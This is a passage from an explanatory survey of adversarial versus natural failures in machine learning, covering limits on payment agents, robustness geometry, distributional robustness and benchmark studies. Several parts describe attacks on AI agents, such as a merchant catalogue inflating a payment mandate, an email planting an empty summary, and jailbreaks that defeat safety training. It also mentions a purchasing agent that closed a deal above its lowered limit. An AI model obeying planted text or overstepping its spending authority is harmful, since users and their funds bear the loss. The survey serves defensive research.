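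A company can require human approval for larger payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pays a routine invoice of $3,800 by itself. A payment above $25,000 needs approval from the person who delegated the authority and from a second approver. Their approval covers only that transaction and does not change the agent's standing limits.

The software has to check a spending limit at the time of payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that checked its $20,000 limit only once, at the start of a negotiation lasting several days. Its employer lowered the limit to $10,000 partway through, but the agent closed a deal above the new limit. The paper suggests a final confirmation and a cooling-off period, which gives a person time to cancel. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends enforcing hard limits as close to the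 wallet as possible, so they hold even if the software directing the agent misbehaves.

A refund can make up for a mistake that nobody caught in time, but *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) points out that it can return the money for a purchase while leaving an access credential that came with it active. *Bounded Agents* (2026) therefore gives each agent a separate allowance of irreversible actions, which can only shrink as one agent delegates work to another.

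### When a more robust model is worth its price

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most companies have no immediate need for a robust model, one that attackers can't easily fool. Training one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary model, and robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

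They calculate when a robust model would pay for itself. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *z* the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs *cₙ* and a successful attack costs *cₐ*. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs. Leaving out training costs, their two models do equally well when

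$$c_n(1-p)\,z = c_a\,p\,(A-z)$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to *z = pA*. With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having.

The assumption of equal costs matters a great deal. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, then by the same formula the robust model can give up almost 48 percentage points of accuracy and still break even. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudulent borrower has moved the money to a country that won't help to recover it. A cap on payments limits the cost of a successful attack, *cₐ*, so a company with a low cap needs a robust model less.

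They also recommend making attacks harder to start or less useful. A company could require a credit card to use its model, add hand-written rules, or retrain the model every quarter so that old attacks stop working. Careful checks on a random sample of decisions would show how common attacks are. They reviewed eight publicly documented attacks and found that robust models mattered most where data theft had already exposed a model, or where attackers could study the product at home, as with antivirus software.

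However, they make exceptions for governments, for suppliers whose models end up in other companies' products, and for banks, which attackers target continuously because the rewards are high. By their reasoning, the bank in this example needs both the limits and a more robust model.

### Harm within the permitted authority

An opponent can still do anything the limits allow. The assistant that hid a contract deadline from its user did so by marking an email as read, which was within its authority.

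Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActWithin*, calculate how much harm remains in a small example. A company leaves an agent to make four payments, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. It approves the original recipient and one alternative for each payment, and allows at most one switch to an alternative. The company then decides to switch the payment of 12, but the payment service can't verify this decision before the money is due. Meanwhile, an attacker has taken control of the agent.

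If the company caps the total that may go to alternative recipients, the cap must be at least 12, or the largest payment could never be switched. The attacker can then send 12 units to the old recipient and all three payments of 4 to alternatives, so all 24 units go to the wrong people. A limit of one switched payment reduces the loss to 16. The attacker can still send 12 units to the old recipient and switch one payment of 4, but the other two payments arrive correctly.

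No rule can reduce the loss further without blocking something the company approved. Switching only that payment of 4 was a permitted plan, and the service cannot tell which plan is current. Every payment in both attacks carries a valid signature. If the payments can wait until the service has verified the decision, the loss falls to zero, which no cap can achieve.

A limit also fails if an opponent's input can get the system to raise it. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) describes such an attack on an agent that shops using Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which signed permissions authorise each payment. A merchant's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need authority for up to $80. The model that compares permissions with the user's request accepts this, and the merchant charges $80. The paper proposes that a fixed rule outside the model decide when to ask the user.

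Limits on an agent's authority also don't cover the text it shows to people. In FIDES, the second model summarises untrusted emails, and one of those emails could contain an instruction to return an empty summary. Costa and colleagues don't try to prevent this, although the software could mark the summary as untrusted on the screen. If a user pays an invoice because of a false summary, the user is acting on their own authority, so no limit on the agent applies.

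This weakens human approval too. An approver who sees only the agent's description of an invoice may be approving the attacker's false account of it. Danks had a similar worry about intelligence analysts who rely on software summaries. Narisetty and colleagues add that people who approve many actions grow tired of checking them. An attacker can exploit this by making the harmful request look routine.

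### The useful work given up

Strict separation reduces task completion by widely varying amounts across tests. Du and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 42.5% of AgentDojo's tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 86.0% for an undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues report a far smaller drop, from 84% to 77%. The tests used different models, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Completion also depends on how strict the checks are. Garby and Gordon (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes.

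AgentDojo's tasks may also be unusually easy for designs that plan ahead. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this, and in which some of the strangers' instructions are helpful, such as a checkout page's request that the user log in first. Du and colleagues used this benchmark to test their limits on totals. CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks even without an attack, while an undefended agent completed 68.3%.

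Du and colleagues were promoting their own alternative, RATION, which completed 63.3% of these tasks and, with all its controls on, let through only 1.4% of attacks. But RATION allows the planner to read untrusted text, so an attack can still change what the agent does within its limits. On a third benchmark, where an automated attacker wrote the attacks, 16.5% succeeded. A company that wants a stronger guarantee has to keep the agent away from tasks in which untrusted text must change the plan, and many customers will want an agent for those tasks.

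### Cars and weapons

A driverless car has no trusted source for most of what it needs to know. It must act on what its cameras show, and anyone on the pavement can influence that. Software agents face a similar problem when a consequential action has to depend on untrusted content, which Narisetty and colleagues call the deepest open problem for defences of this kind. The usual answer is to ask the user to confirm the action, but that takes too long for a car in traffic.

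Limits on authority still reduce the harm. A car that can't exceed 20 mph has at most a quarter of the kinetic energy it would have at 40 mph, whatever someone shows its cameras. But the measures from finance don't carry over well, because a collision can't be reversed the way a payment can, and a car that stops to wait for approval may cause one.

The same is true of weapons. A commander can limit an autonomous weapon to a certain area, a few hours and a fixed number of shots, and the enemy can't loosen those limits by disguising a target. But the weapon still chooses targets within those limits from what its sensors pick up. If the enemy can make an ambulance look like a missile launcher, a weapon limited to one shot can still destroy the ambulance.

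## The case that natural and adversarial failures are one problem

Limits on a system's authority reduce the harm an error can do but don't remove the error. Removing errors would protect against both accidents and opponents, because the same set of errors exposes a system to both. The retired teacher's boat payment happened to be one that the bank's model gets wrong, while the thief searched for one. If the model made far fewer mistakes, honest customers would run into them less often and the thief would have fewer to find.

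On this view, an adversary is an unusually efficient tester. The flaw that a thief exploits was in the model before he arrived, and an honest customer might eventually have run into it.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) makes this case for image classifiers. Some researchers were trying to make classifiers robust to deliberate alterations, and others to blur, noise and fog. Ford and colleagues concluded that the two groups seemed to be "attacking essentially the same problem in two different ways".

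### Why errors in random noise imply errors close by

Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) explain in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that random noise has to be very strong before it fools most neural networks. Yet for almost any image that a network gets right, researchers can change the network's answer with an alteration too faint for a person to notice. Ford and colleagues showed that both facts can follow from the same error set.

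An image stored as *n* numbers is a point in *n*-dimensional space. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so *n* is 3,072. Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount with standard deviation *σ* to each number. Let *μ* be the share of noisy copies of an image that the model gets wrong, assuming that the noise never changes the right answer.

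The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each number in its input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The boundary between its right and wrong answers is flat, and the errors fill the entire region beyond it, called a half-space. Let *d* be the distance from the original image to the boundary.

1. Noise can carry the image across the boundary only by moving it straight towards the boundary. Movement parallel to the boundary makes no difference.
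2. The movement towards the boundary is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation *σ*, however many dimensions the image has.
3. A noisy copy is an error if that number exceeds *d*. The probability of this is *Φ(−d/σ)*, where *Φ(t)* is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *t*.

Setting this probability equal to *μ* and solving for the distance gives

$$\mu=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

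Suppose the model gets 1% of noisy copies wrong when *σ* is 0.1. The inverse normal function of 0.01 is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33*σ*, or 0.23, from the original. The noisy copies are typically *σ√n* away, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image. An opponent can therefore cause an error with a change less than a twentieth the size of the random noise, which causes one only 1% of the time. The noise is spread over 3,072 directions, nearly all of them harmless, while the opponent puts the whole change into the direction of the nearest error. With only three dimensions, the typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, and the opponent would have no such advantage.

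According to the formula, cutting the error rate from one noisy copy in a hundred to one in a million would only roughly double the distance to the nearest error, to 0.48. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, Ford and colleagues calculated that even in very strong noise, with a *σ* of 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ to push the nearest error beyond a distance of 5, a change that people can barely see.

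### How closely neural networks match the formula

A neural network's boundary isn't flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several networks. For each test image, they measured the noise level at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then ran an attack program to find the nearest error. Most images lay close to the line the formula predicts.

In one example, a network misclassified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The noisy copies were typically at a distance of about 31 from the original. The formula put the nearest poodle error at 0.246, and the attack program found one at 0.189. When any wrong answer counted, the program found an error at 0.024. The poodle calculation alone would have greatly overstated the margin of safety, though some of that gap may come from noisy copies that the network misclassified as other things.

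For images that already contain noise, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality links the error rate to the distance to the nearest error, without any assumption about the boundary. In the original isoperimetric inequality, the circle has the shortest perimeter of all flat shapes with a given area. The Gaussian version replaces area with probability. Among all error sets that noise hits with probability *μ*, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) has the smallest share of noisy images within a given distance of an error. Any other shape, such as a ball or a scattering of small islands, has at least as many noisy images that close to an error.

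The median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is therefore at most *−σΦ⁻¹(μ)*, for any model. If a network gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at a *σ* of 0.1, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99.6% lie within 0.5. The theorem covers only the noisy copies, so the original photograph could be further from an error.

Ford and colleagues measured how close five networks came to this limit. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and searched for the error nearest to each copy. The median distances were close to the largest the theorem allows, so these networks could not have become much more robust on noisy images without making fewer errors in noise. One of them had gone through *adversarial training*, in which a model trains on attacks against itself to learn to resist them. It withstood larger alterations, mainly because it also made fewer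 errors in noise.

Engineers can also use the connection to build a defence. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes a classifier that collects a network's answers on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common one. If the network gives the most common answer with probability *p_A* and the runner-up with probability *p_B*, no change smaller than *R* can alter the result:

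$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

If the network is right on 99% of noisy copies and gives the same wrong answer on the rest, *R* is again 0.23 at a *σ* of 0.1. The same 1% error rate that puts a linear model's nearest error at a distance of 0.23 also guarantees that the majority vote stays correct up to that distance. Reliability in random noise then protects against every opponent whose changes stay within that distance, including unforeseen ones.

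Ford and colleagues found that remedies for one kind of failure also helped with the other. On a set of 15 kinds of image corruption, adversarial training raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.3% to 80.9%, and training on moderate noise raised it to 81.2%. Training on noise gave some protection against attacks. They also tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken. Those defences had made errors harder for attack programs to find but had not removed them, and none improved accuracy in noise. Their developers could have discovered the problem by testing accuracy in random noise, which takes little computation.

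### One formula for drift and attack

The argument also has a general form that doesn't depend on images or Gaussian noise. A developer who isn't sure which distribution a system will face can list the possible ones in a set *𝒬* and choose the model *f* whose worst expected loss over that set is smallest:

$$\min_{f}\ \max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[L(f(x),\,y)\big]$$

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces this approach to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of how many newspapers a seller should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. If *𝒬* contains only the tested distribution, the formula minimises natural risk. A slightly larger set allows for natural drift, and a set that covers every input an opponent can produce allows for attack. The formula can also express adversarial risk, because *𝒬* can contain every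 distribution that results from replacing each ordinary input *x* with something in *A(x)*.

The bank's model gets one payment in a thousand wrong. If the bank keeps that model, the worst error rate depends on the set:

| Distributions in the set | What the set represents | Worst error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the tested one | No change | 0.1% |
| Any in which no payment is more than five times as common as in the test | Natural drift | 0.5% |
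| Any with 99% of payments as tested and 1% of any kind | An opponent who sends one payment in a hundred | 1.1% |
| All distributions | An opponent who sends everything | 100% |

For the last row, Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst distribution reduces to the single worst input, because an average can't exceed its largest term and the opponent can send the same input every time.

In the table, drift and attack are the same problem with sets of different sizes, but progress on one may still do little for the other. If the bank improves the model until it gets only one payment in a million wrong, the error rates in the first two rows fall a thousandfold. The third falls only from 1.1% to 1.0%, because the opponent still sends a payment that works, and the fourth stays at 100%.

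A developer who prepares for drift also can't count on protection from attack. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) explains that the guarantee holds when the set of distributions contains the true one. A thief's payments can easily fall outside a set chosen for drift.

### Safety training that covers less than the model can do

Jailbreaks of language models are another reason to connect attacks with unfamiliar inputs. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) studied these prompts, which get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Developers first train a model on an enormous range of text, then on a much narrower range of examples that teach it to refuse harmful requests, so the model acquires abilities that the safety training never covers. It may understand an oddly presented request even though the request looks nothing like the ones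 it learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues call this "mismatched generalization".

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests based on the companies' own safety tests. When the requests were undisguised, GPT-4 complied with 3% of them and Claude with none. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. On 317 new requests, at least one of the three strongest attacks worked 96% of the time on GPT-4 and 99% of the time on Claude. Claude refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but this training didn't protect it from other kinds of attack.

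GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and less capable model, couldn't understand some of the disguised requests, so those attacks failed. GPT-4 understood them and sometimes complied, because its safety training didn't cover this new ability. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not by itself solve the problem, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the models they protect.

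These success rates are out of date, since both companies have replaced the models several times, but researchers still use the explanation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis but notes that the reasons for such failures are still not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new support for it from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

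Wei and colleagues proposed a second cause, competing objectives, which doesn't fit the idea of a single problem. A model learns both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. Such a prompt needn't be unfamiliar, and Wei and colleagues doubt that more data would fix the conflict. They also point out that a jailbreak brings out an ability the model already has, whereas an altered photograph causes a classifier to make a mistake. Both failures belong in an error set that includes harmful outputs, but making a model more accurate doesn't make it more likely to refuse.

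### Using an artificial opponent to find accidental failures

If the same errors cause accidents and let attacks succeed, a developer can use attacks to find those errors before they cause accidents. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind tried this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) with a simulated car that had to avoid walls and a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. In the median case, the humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who chose starting positions at random would have needed more than 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing one fall, which is more episodes than the humanoid's entire training.

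Their method used what had gone wrong during training:

1. They collected failures from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often.
2. They trained a separate network on these records to predict how likely a given starting condition was to end in failure.
3. They drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed.

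For the humanoid, this search found a fall after a median of 33 episodes. For the car, it found a crash after 5 episodes, while random testing took 1,000. When Uesato and colleagues compared the two methods on each agent, the median reduction in episodes was 3,100-fold for the humanoid and 198-fold for the car.

The adversary could choose only starting conditions that the agent might meet naturally, so every failure it found would eventually have occurred by chance. Uesato and colleagues also used a related search to estimate how often the agent would fail by accident. Because this search oversampled risky conditions, they weighted each result by how often its starting condition occurs naturally relative to how often the search chose it, much as statisticians correct for drift. They needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence,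 compared with 510,000 under random testing.

When the researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never fell in random testing, which left no way to choose among them. The adversarial search picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have picked. The method assumes that earlier versions fail in ways related to the final one, and these were simple simulated agents from 2018. Still, the result is the clearest case of adversarial research improving ordinary reliability.

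### How much an opponent loses when errors become rarer

The evidence from images covers a narrow kind of attack. Ford and colleagues studied small alterations, which Gilmer had argued a year earlier were seldom the attacker's best option. For a few images, they also examined much larger changes that left the image recognisable. They found that protecting against these changes would probably require removing all errors within a distance comparable to that between two unrelated photographs.

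Training can also reduce some errors while increasing others. Adversarial training improved average accuracy on corrupted images, but it reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% in the most severe low-contrast test and from 76.6% to 44.2% in the heaviest fog. For a network that read handwritten digits, it made small alterations less effective but reduced accuracy in one kind of random noise from 81.4% to 27.5%.

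Training on noise also left many inputs in the error set. One network reached 99.9% accuracy on the noisy images it had trained on, but only 77.5% on new images with the same amount of noise.

More recent work suggests that the error set is far larger than tests with natural images reveal. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimated the number of dimensions in which images vary when a network assigns them to the same class, such as cats, with more than 90% confidence. Real photographs of one class vary in about 20 dimensions at most. The images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigned to one class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, and many of them would look like static to a person. This network classified 94.78% of normal test images correctly, but small adversarial changes could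 fool it on every one.

Salvatore and colleagues also found the pattern in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text, so it wasn't limited to small networks with fixed categories. The figure for CLIP was more than 135,000 of about 150,000 dimensions. A caption of random letters gave much the same result as a meaningful one.

Their results partly support the idea of a single problem. Across 18 networks, those that accepted images in fewer dimensions resisted attacks better, so shrinking the set of wrongly accepted images seems to help. But even the most robust networks still accepted vastly more images than people would. A camera on a street will almost never record static that a network classifies as a cat, so a developer learns little about those errors by driving more miles. But someone trying to unlock a stolen phone with face recognition can submit any image that the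 network wrongly accepts.

A developer can also remove errors that are of no use to an attacker. The bank's model blocked legitimate payments for the teacher's boat and the December presents, but a thief needs it to approve a fraudulent payment. If the bank stopped the model from blocking unusual purchases, its error rate would fall and honest customers would be happier, but the thief would be no worse off and might even gain, because the model would now approve more unusual payments.

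Even when the bank removes some errors the thief could have used, he needs only one that remains. Programs that play Go better than any human have lost to opponents who searched for the programs' weaknesses. Rarer errors are harder to find, but guided search weakens this protection. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, the humanoid failed by chance about a hundred times less often than the car, but the guided search needed only about seven times as many episodes to make it fail. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that making accidents a hundred times rarer may make attacks far less than a hundred times harder.

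## The case that they are two problems

An opponent can sometimes fool a model even when what the model has learned is true. Suppose the bank's honest customers usually quote an invoice number in the payment reference, and thieves usually leave the reference blank. A model that treats an invoice number as a sign of honesty will be right about most honest customers, this year and next, but a thief can fool it by typing an invoice number.

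People who see two problems base their argument on cases like this one. Accidents happen mostly where the training data were thin, as with the boat in Croatia, while many attacks exploit patterns that were common in the data. If so, the two kinds of failure need different remedies and different evidence of safety, and a developer who makes progress on one can't assume progress on the other.

### Useful patterns that an opponent can change

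Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave this idea a precise form. They call any function *f* that turns an input into a number a feature. Let *y* be +1 for an honest payment and −1 for a fraudulent one. A feature is useful if it agrees with *y* on average, and robustly useful if it still agrees after the opponent has made the worst alteration available:

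$$\text{useful: }\ \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0\qquad\quad \text{robustly useful: }\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x'\in A(x)} y\,f(x')\Big]>0$$

Suppose a sample has equal numbers of honest and fraudulent payments, and 90% of honest customers and 10% of thieves quote an invoice number in the payment reference. Let *f* be +1 if the reference contains an invoice number and −1 if it doesn't. The first average is then 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. If every thief starts quoting an invoice number, the honest half of the sample still averages 0.8 but the fraudulent half averages −1, so the overall average falls to −0.1. The feature is therefore useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards anything that predicts the answer, so it gives the model no reason to avoid such features.

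To show that image classifiers rely on features of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrong to a person:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, whose photographs fall into ten categories.
2. They took each training photograph, for example of a dog, chose another category, such as cat, and altered the pixels very slightly until the classifier answered "cat". A person would still see a dog.
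3. They labeled the altered photograph "cat".
4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these photographs and labels alone.
5. They tested the new classifier on ordinary, unaltered photographs with the right labels.

The faint alterations must have contained real information about what cats look like to a classifier, even though people can't see it. If they had only triggered quirks of the first classifier, the new one would have learned nothing useful about real cats. When the researchers chose the wrong categories at random, the new classifier got 63.3% of the ordinary photographs right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training. In a stricter version, they gave every photograph of one category the same wrong label, so anything visible in the pictures taught the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%.

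This result is consistent with the geometry that Ford and colleagues worked out, which describes how far away the nearest error is but not why it is there. However, it suggests that some remedies for accidents won't work against attacks. If the bank adds last December's payments to its training data, the model will probably block fewer gift payments. The same data will also show that honest people quote invoice numbers, so the model probably still won't stop an attacker who quotes one.

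The result also helps explain why an attack on one model often works on others. Models that learn from similar data tend to pick up the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five other types of network on their mislabeled photographs. Attacks on the original classifier most often fooled the types that learned the most from those photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues didn't claim that every attack works this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) measured how many do. Crawford and colleagues first repeated the mislabeling experiment and got similar results, 62.0% and 33.4%. They then compared each attacked model with four others that differed only in their random starting values. If an alteration also changes how the other models respond to the image, it probably exploits a feature of the data. If it fools only the model under attack,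 they call it an adversarial bug.

The mixture depended on how much the attacker could change. When each colour value could move by only one step out of 255, about 64% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model hardly affected the other four. With eight steps, only 0.2% were of this kind. Small random crops, rotations and colour changes restored the model's right answer on about 86% of the bugs, while the usual sort of attack still produced the same wrong answer 95% of the time.

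So the argument from cause holds for many attacks on images, but not all. An adversarial bug is a stray error in one model, much as the one-problem view describes. An attacker with a little more freedom mostly uses features that the model correctly learned, given how its developers trained it.

### What happened to 326 image classifiers

If the two kinds of failure had one cause, a remedy for either should usually help with both. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test so far, scoring 326 publicly available classifiers on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. One score measures accuracy under attack by two standard programs that make small changes to the pixels. Another measures accuracy on photographs corrupted by noise, blur, fog or heavy compression. A third measures accuracy on new domains, such as sketches, silhouettes and paintings of the same kinds of object.

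Each score is relative to the model's accuracy on ordinary photographs. Without this adjustment, a more accurate model would look more robust merely because it started higher. If *a* is the ordinary accuracy, and *a₁* and *a₂* are the accuracies under the two attacks, the attack score is the geometric mean of two ratios:

$$\text{attack score}=\sqrt{\frac{a_1}{a}\times\frac{a_2}{a}}$$

If a model gets 80% of ordinary photographs right, 40% under one attack and 10% under the other, its ratios are 0.5 and 0.125, and its score is their geometric mean, 0.25. The new-domain score is the geometric mean of five such ratios, one for each collection of images. A score of 1 means the model does as well as it does on ordinary photographs, and a score above 1 means it does better on the new images. One version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scored 1.04.

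Hesse and colleagues then compared groups of models that differed mainly in one respect. Each cell below gives the average score without the change, then with it.

| Change | Under attack | Corrupted images | New domains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.60 → 0.63 |
| A long-training recipe (600 passes through the data) | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.06 | 0.52 → 0.31 |
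| Learning from images with text (vision-language models) | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 |
| A larger training set, for Transformer networks | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.69 |
| Learning from unlabeled images first, then from labeled ones | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 |

Adversarial training more than quadrupled the attack score, while the small changes in its other two scores could be due to chance. Vision-language models show the reverse pattern. On average they lost no accuracy on sketches and paintings, where comparable ordinary models lost almost half of theirs, but they did worse under attack. Measuring these losses relative to accuracy on ordinary photographs makes the vision-language models look slightly better, because they got only 74% of those photographs right, compared with 81% for the ordinary models. In absolute terms, they still got roughly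 74% of the new-domain images right, compared with 45%.

Some of these figures depend on the attack. Hesse and colleagues repeated the comparison with AutoAttack, a widely used combination of four attacks that reduces nearly every model without adversarial training to a score below 0.1. Adversarial training still raised the score from 0.04 to 0.68, but the long-training recipe raised it only from 0.03 to 0.05, so most of the recipe's apparent resistance was to weaker attacks. Its performance on corrupted images also fell so steeply that another group should check the result. The recipe is therefore poor evidence for a trade-off, although it shows that a developer could be badly misled by testing only one kind of robustness.

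The vision-language result became clearer under AutoAttack. In the original test, the drop under attack was small enough that chance might explain it. With AutoAttack, the score fell from 0.09 to 0.01, which chance is unlikely to explain. The last row of the table's apparent support for the one-problem view became weaker. Learning first from unlabeled images improved all three scores in the original test, but under AutoAttack the score was 0.07 with or without it.

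Hesse and colleagues also ranked all 326 models on each score. They found no statistically significant correlation between robustness under attack and robustness to either corrupted images or new domains. If the rankings were unrelated, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong as the observed one 84% of the time for corrupted images and 15% of the time for new domains. The 15% figure is low enough that a weak link between robustness under attack and robustness to new domains remains possible.

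### Separating robustness from general accuracy

An earlier study, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), had reached a similar conclusion by another route. The researchers ran 204 ImageNet models, including 86 with training or design features meant to make them robust, under 213 test conditions. They were interested in natural shifts, meaning new, unmodified photographs. One example is ImageNetV2, a second test set that some of the same researchers had collected earlier by repeating the procedure for the original one.

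Every ordinary model did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set, but the size of the loss was almost perfectly predictable from the original accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore credited a model with robustness only if it beat that prediction. Let *acc₁* be a model's accuracy on the original test, *acc₂* its accuracy on the new one, and *β* the accuracy on the new test that ordinary models with the same *acc₁* achieve. The *effective robustness* is

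$$\rho=\text{acc}_2-\beta(\text{acc}_1)$$

By this measure, resistance to attack was unrelated to robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of −0.05. The correlation for artificial corruptions such as blur and noise was 0.24. Only training on much more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. At best, it reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 percentage points to 7.5.

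Taori and colleagues found exceptions. In one test, they took short runs of video frames that a person would find nearly identical and scored each model on its worst frame in each run. Models with adversarial training beat the prediction by an average of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. This makes sense, because neighbouring frames differ only slightly and these models had trained on small changes. But adversarial training had also lowered their general accuracy. Compared with other models of the same common type, ResNet-50, those with adversarial training were still 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames in the first set and 0.7 points less accurate in the second.

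The other exception was a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. One model trained against attacks beat the prediction there by 22.7 points and its ordinary counterpart by 5.7. Training against attacks can therefore help with some kinds of natural novelty, though nobody could have told which kinds from the attack score alone.

### Why training against attacks can make backgrounds matter more

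A defense against attacks can make some accidents more likely. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi proved this for a simple linear model in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022).

Suppose a model uses two numbers to tell waterbirds from landbirds, one for the bird's shape and one for the background. In the training photographs, both are +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, because ducks are usually on water. The model multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and labels the bird a waterbird if the total is positive.

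A model that puts a weight of 1 on shape and 0 on background gets every training photograph right. So does a model that puts ½ on each, and both give totals of +1 and −1. Now let an opponent change the two numbers by a combined distance of *ε*. The most that the opponent can shift the total is *ε* times the length of the list of weights *θ*:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ \theta\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_2$$

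An attack of size *ε* can change the score by at most *ε* for the model that uses only shape. For the model that uses both numbers, the limit is *ε*√(¼+¼), or about 0.71*ε*, because the opponent has to divide the effort between them. An attack on the second model must therefore be 41% larger to succeed, so adversarial training favours that model. But if a duck appears in a wood, its shape contributes +½ and the background −½, so the second model's score is zero and it can't identify the bird. The model that uses only shape still gets the duck right.

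The effect depends on how the opponent is limited. If the opponent can change each number independently by up to *ε*, the shift is *ε* for both models. Using the background then brings no advantage, unless background signals are so strong that changes of this size barely affect them.

Moayeri and colleagues looked for the effect in 20 adversarially trained image classifiers, covering two network sizes, both kinds of limit and five attack strengths. One test used objects pasted onto new backgrounds, taken either from the same category or from a random one. Random backgrounds reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by 9.7% relative to its accuracy with matching backgrounds. For a ResNet-50 trained against strong attacks with a combined limit, the reduction was 18.9%. Nine of the ten models trained under a combined limit depended on backgrounds more than ordinary models did, compared with five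 of the ten trained under a separate limit for each pixel value. The theory predicted a difference in that direction.

The damage depended on how the photographs differed from the training data. On photographs with noise or blur, which degrade the object and the background alike, the models' accuracy fell no more than expected from their lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. It fell further on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects that people photographed at home in unusual positions and settings. Moayeri and colleagues concluded that adversarial training reduces natural robustness when new conditions break a link that held in the training data, such as the one between ducks and water.

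The proof assumes the object and its background are completely separate features, which is rarely true of real photographs, and the experiments used fairly small networks. But the mechanism isn't specific to images. If the bank hardened its model by making it rely on many weak signals, a thief would have to fake more of them, but a customer who moved abroad might change most of them at once.

### Separate standards and separate evidence

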